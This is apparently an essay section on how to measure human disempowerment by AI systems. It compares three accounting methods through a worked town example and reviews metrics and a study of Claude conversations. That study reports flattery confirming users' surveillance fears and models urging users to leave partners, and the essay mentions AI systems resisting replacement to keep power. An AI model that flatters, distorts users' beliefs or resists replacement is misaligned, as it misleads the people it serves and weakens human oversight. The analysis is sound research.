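The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose people in the town once made 100 decisions a year. They now make 90 of these, and AI systems make the other 10, plus 50 new ones, such as which pothole to repair next. People now make 90 of the 150 decisions, or 60%, but they have lost only 10% of the decisions they used to make.

The 60% figure measures what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, because it falls when AI systems add decisions of their own. The 10% figure is an absolute loss, but far milder than what they call absolute disempowerment, in which people might struggle to meet even basic needs.

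Now suppose a tester reruns the AI systems and 20 of their 60 decisions come out differently. If only the stable decisions count as held, the AI systems hold 40 of the 150, or about 27%. Nobody holds the 20 that changed, or about 13%.

| Way of accounting | People | AI systems | No holder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through, all 150 decisions | 100% | Not listed | 0% |
| AI-held, all 150 decisions | 60% | 27% | 13% |
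| AI-held, only the 130 that somebody holds | 69% | 31% | Left out |
| Human-loss, all 150 decisions | 60% | Not listed | 40% |
| Human-loss, the original 100 decisions | 90% | Not listed | 10% |

Every row except the first assumes that no principal wanted the results the AI systems produced. If the town had wanted some of those results, the AI systems' influence over them would be borrowed, and people's share would be higher. A single rerun is also a crude test of stability, since a system that consistently had a 70% chance of choosing one option would still give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs.

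The influence that AI systems hold did not necessarily come from people. If the 10 decisions that people gave up are all among the 20 that changed, the AI systems hold 27% of the influence without having taken any of it from people, and the town has in effect left those 10 decisions to a coin toss. If all 10 are stable, a quarter of the AI systems' influence used to belong to people.

The 60% depends on how one counts decisions. If the new work counts as 5,000 small decisions instead of 50, people's share drops below 2%, although nothing in the town has changed. The 10% loss avoids this problem, but only by ignoring the new decisions. If those include which residents receive notice of public meetings, people may have lost a good deal of influence that the original 100 decisions don't cover. Weighting each decision by how much it matters to residents would help, but somebody would have to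 choose the weights.

### What existing measures count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic, cultural and political metrics. The economic ones include labour's share of GDP, an AI share counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much these systems spend without supervision. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content AI systems produce and how common personal relationships with them are. The political ones include the role of AI systems in law and policymaking, how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, because people may lose control of laws that they can't understand without AI.

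This list mixes ways of accounting. Labour's share and the effectiveness of democratic procedures concern the human side, so they fit human-loss accounting. The AI shares of GDP and of content fit AI-held accounting better, but they measure activity rather than influence. A film studio could generate every frame with AI and still decide everything that happens in the film. Labour's share can also mislead. If it falls because more money goes to shareholders, workers have lost influence, but humanity as a whole may not have, because shareholders are people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power that ends up with a few people from power that passes to AI systems, but labour's share would fall in either case.

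The online dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* presents indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and social systems as a way to follow gradual disempowerment. It therefore uses AI-held accounting to warn of a human loss, which assumes that AI gains come at people's expense.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a related problem with AI adoption figures. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may have given up control, or they may just be getting more done. The post suggests also interviewing users and checking how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who generates images and picks the best, but adoption figures would count both as users.

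*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) takes the pass-through approach by proposing to track the power of groups such as technology companies and civil society, rather than the power of algorithms. Lazar, a co-author, thinks AI systems can exercise power themselves, so leaving them out is presumably a choice of focus. The index could show control over AI concentrating in a few companies, but not influence passing from people to AI systems, because every party it lists is made up of people. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition metrics can record either change, but only after someone has decided whether an AI system counts as a participant.

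### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One paper describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment. It could also draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

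This definition of disempowerment is about outcomes, whereas influence is an ability. The person with the misleading comment could have written a better one, so they were disempowered without losing that ability. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost an ability but is not disempowered under this definition.

Transcripts rarely reveal people's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness has this potential even without doing anything wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and conversations in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level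 of theirs. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

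The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted views of reality in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people may not realise that a chatbot has misled them, and those who do may never tell it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

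The study uses human-loss accounting, since it records how far people have moved from the truth or from their own values without counting that loss as anyone's gain. That makes sense because often there may be no new holder of the influence people lost. The most common way of distorting reality was flattery, as when Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance. This strengthens a belief, but the belief came from the user. It is different when Claude tells people that their partners are toxic and that they should leave. If another model would have advised patience in the same conversations, the choice of model affects which couples stay together. Finding out would require a swap test.

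The low rates do not show that AI systems have little influence over society. A slight bias that leaves each person's judgement mostly intact can still change a collective outcome if it is repeated across millions of conversations. The rates leave out cases rated "mild", which on the scale for value judgements include subtle influence over a user who stays in charge. The study also has no comparison group. People can get flattery and judgements about their partners from friends and horoscopes too, so the rates do not show how much worse off people are for having talked to Claude.

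### The errors each accounting invites

Pass-through accounting can report full human influence over an outcome that no person chose. In the example of the 150 decisions, it would even report that people had gained influence, because they used to settle 100 decisions and it now credits them with all 150. As a partial check, the forum post suggests giving an AI system's overseers examples they should reject and seeing whether they do. The town could remove the strongest project from a shortlist before the committee sees it. If the committee missed nine out of ten such omissions, it would be hard to credit its members with choosing what was on the list. But one commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such tests mostly catch failures the testers expect. They could miss officials who notice a problem but say nothing because they fear liability.

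AI-held accounting can make a few people's control look like a machine's. Suppose a measure credits the AI systems in a town with 40 results, which gives them 27% of the influence there. An investigator then finds emails in which a software supplier asked for 30 of those results. The AI systems' share falls to about 7%, and the supplier turns out to have the other 20%.

This error may be most likely in the early stages. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* suggests that companies' economic interest in AI is already turning into political interest, and predicts that disempowerment will start with people acting "for their own local reasons". If so, much of what first looks like AI influence will come from people.

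The same error can blur responsibility. If a headline reports that AI systems hold 27% of the influence in a town, the town's officers could use it to claim that the decisions weren't theirs, as instrumentalists fear. Kim and colleagues hope that measuring power will make it easier to challenge, but a figure that names only a machine is difficult to challenge. Anyone who publishes an AI share should therefore name alongside it the people who could change or switch off the system.

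Human-loss accounting cannot show who gained influence or from whom people could recover it. Suppose people's share of influence has fallen to 60% in two towns. In the first, an AI supplier quietly controlled the remaining 40%. In the second, that 40% depended on random variation in the AI systems' answers. Both towns get the same score, although the first may need legal action against the supplier and the second needs only better software.

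A single figure for all people also hides changes in how influence is distributed among them. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* notes that power sometimes concentrates among a few actors. If one official took over all 90 decisions that people still settle, the human share would remain 60%. The score between 0 and 1 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the same limitation, and the paper acknowledges that anyone using it in practice would have to specify how influence is distributed. AI-held accounting also has this problem unless it lists people separately.

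### Whether a measure has to name a holder

There is a good argument that a measure of disempowerment needs to count only human influence. The worry is that people will lose the ability to shape their society, which could happen whether that ability passes to a company, an AI system or nobody. Philosophers may disagree for decades about whether AI systems are agents, and a town should be able to find out whether its residents still have a say before they agree. Such a measure would also be harder to manipulate by relabelling, because moving influence from "AI systems" to "nobody" would leave it unchanged.

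The reply is that what people should do about a loss depends on who or what now has the influence. If the supplier has it, the town can write a stricter contract or find another supplier. If the influence comes from a leaning in the model that nobody chose, the town needs a clearer instruction or a different model. If the outcome depends on chance, averaging several runs may be enough. And if the committee has stopped checking, its members need more time to read the applications.

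Whether people can regain their influence may also depend on what holds it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people no longer have any realistic way to restore their influence. A coin will not resist being replaced, but a company might lobby against it, and an AI system with broad goals might try to prevent it. Bales lists avoiding replacement among the reasons such systems could seek power over people. Two societies in which people hold the same share of influence today could therefore differ greatly in their chances of regaining what people have lost.

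The reply is convincing about remedies, but it doesn't show that every measure has to credit AI systems with influence. The town can run a swap test, discover that its model makes the difference and replace it without deciding whether the model held any influence. It does need to know whether the model was pursuing a goal. If the system favours whatever comes first in the file, shuffling the applications solves the problem. If it pursues reach, hiding the number of residents each project serves might fail, because the system could infer it from bus routes and school names. Measuring human influence is enough to detect a loss, but anyone trying to reverse that loss has to ask whether the system is pursuing a goal.

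### One figure or several

Since the three ways of accounting disagree, one could report a range. In the example with 150 decisions, people's share would be "between 60% and 100%". The range comes from using different rules to count the same known facts, so it should not be read as a margin of error. People settled 60% of the decisions, and the 100% comes from a rule that credits people with everything. More evidence would not narrow the range, and its midpoint, 80%, does not measure anything. Interested parties would probably quote whichever figure suited them, such as 100% for a software supplier or 60% for a campaigner.

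Kim and colleagues list measuring power as a single number among the common mistakes, and propose an index that combines several dimensions. A single number still has some appeal. They point out that the Human Development Index has drawn policymakers' attention beyond growth and income, partly because it is so easy to read.

It would be better to publish the counts from which anyone can calculate the shares. For the town, these are 90 decisions that people settled, none in which an AI system produced what a principal wanted, 40 that reflect the systems' own stable leanings, and 20 that nobody holds. The town should also report how many of the original 100 decisions people still settle, and how the human part is divided among people. Someone who prefers pass-through accounting can add everything up, and someone who cares only about the human side can ignore the rest. Publishing the counts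 also prevents false trends. If the town used pass-through accounting one year and human-loss accounting the next, people's influence would seem to drop by 40 points even if nothing had changed.

A range makes sense for the individual shares when evidence is missing. If nobody can establish whether the supplier wanted 10 of the 40 stable results, the AI systems' share is between 20% and 27%, and people's is between 60% and 67%. These ranges would narrow if the supplier opened its records, unlike the range from 60% to 100%.
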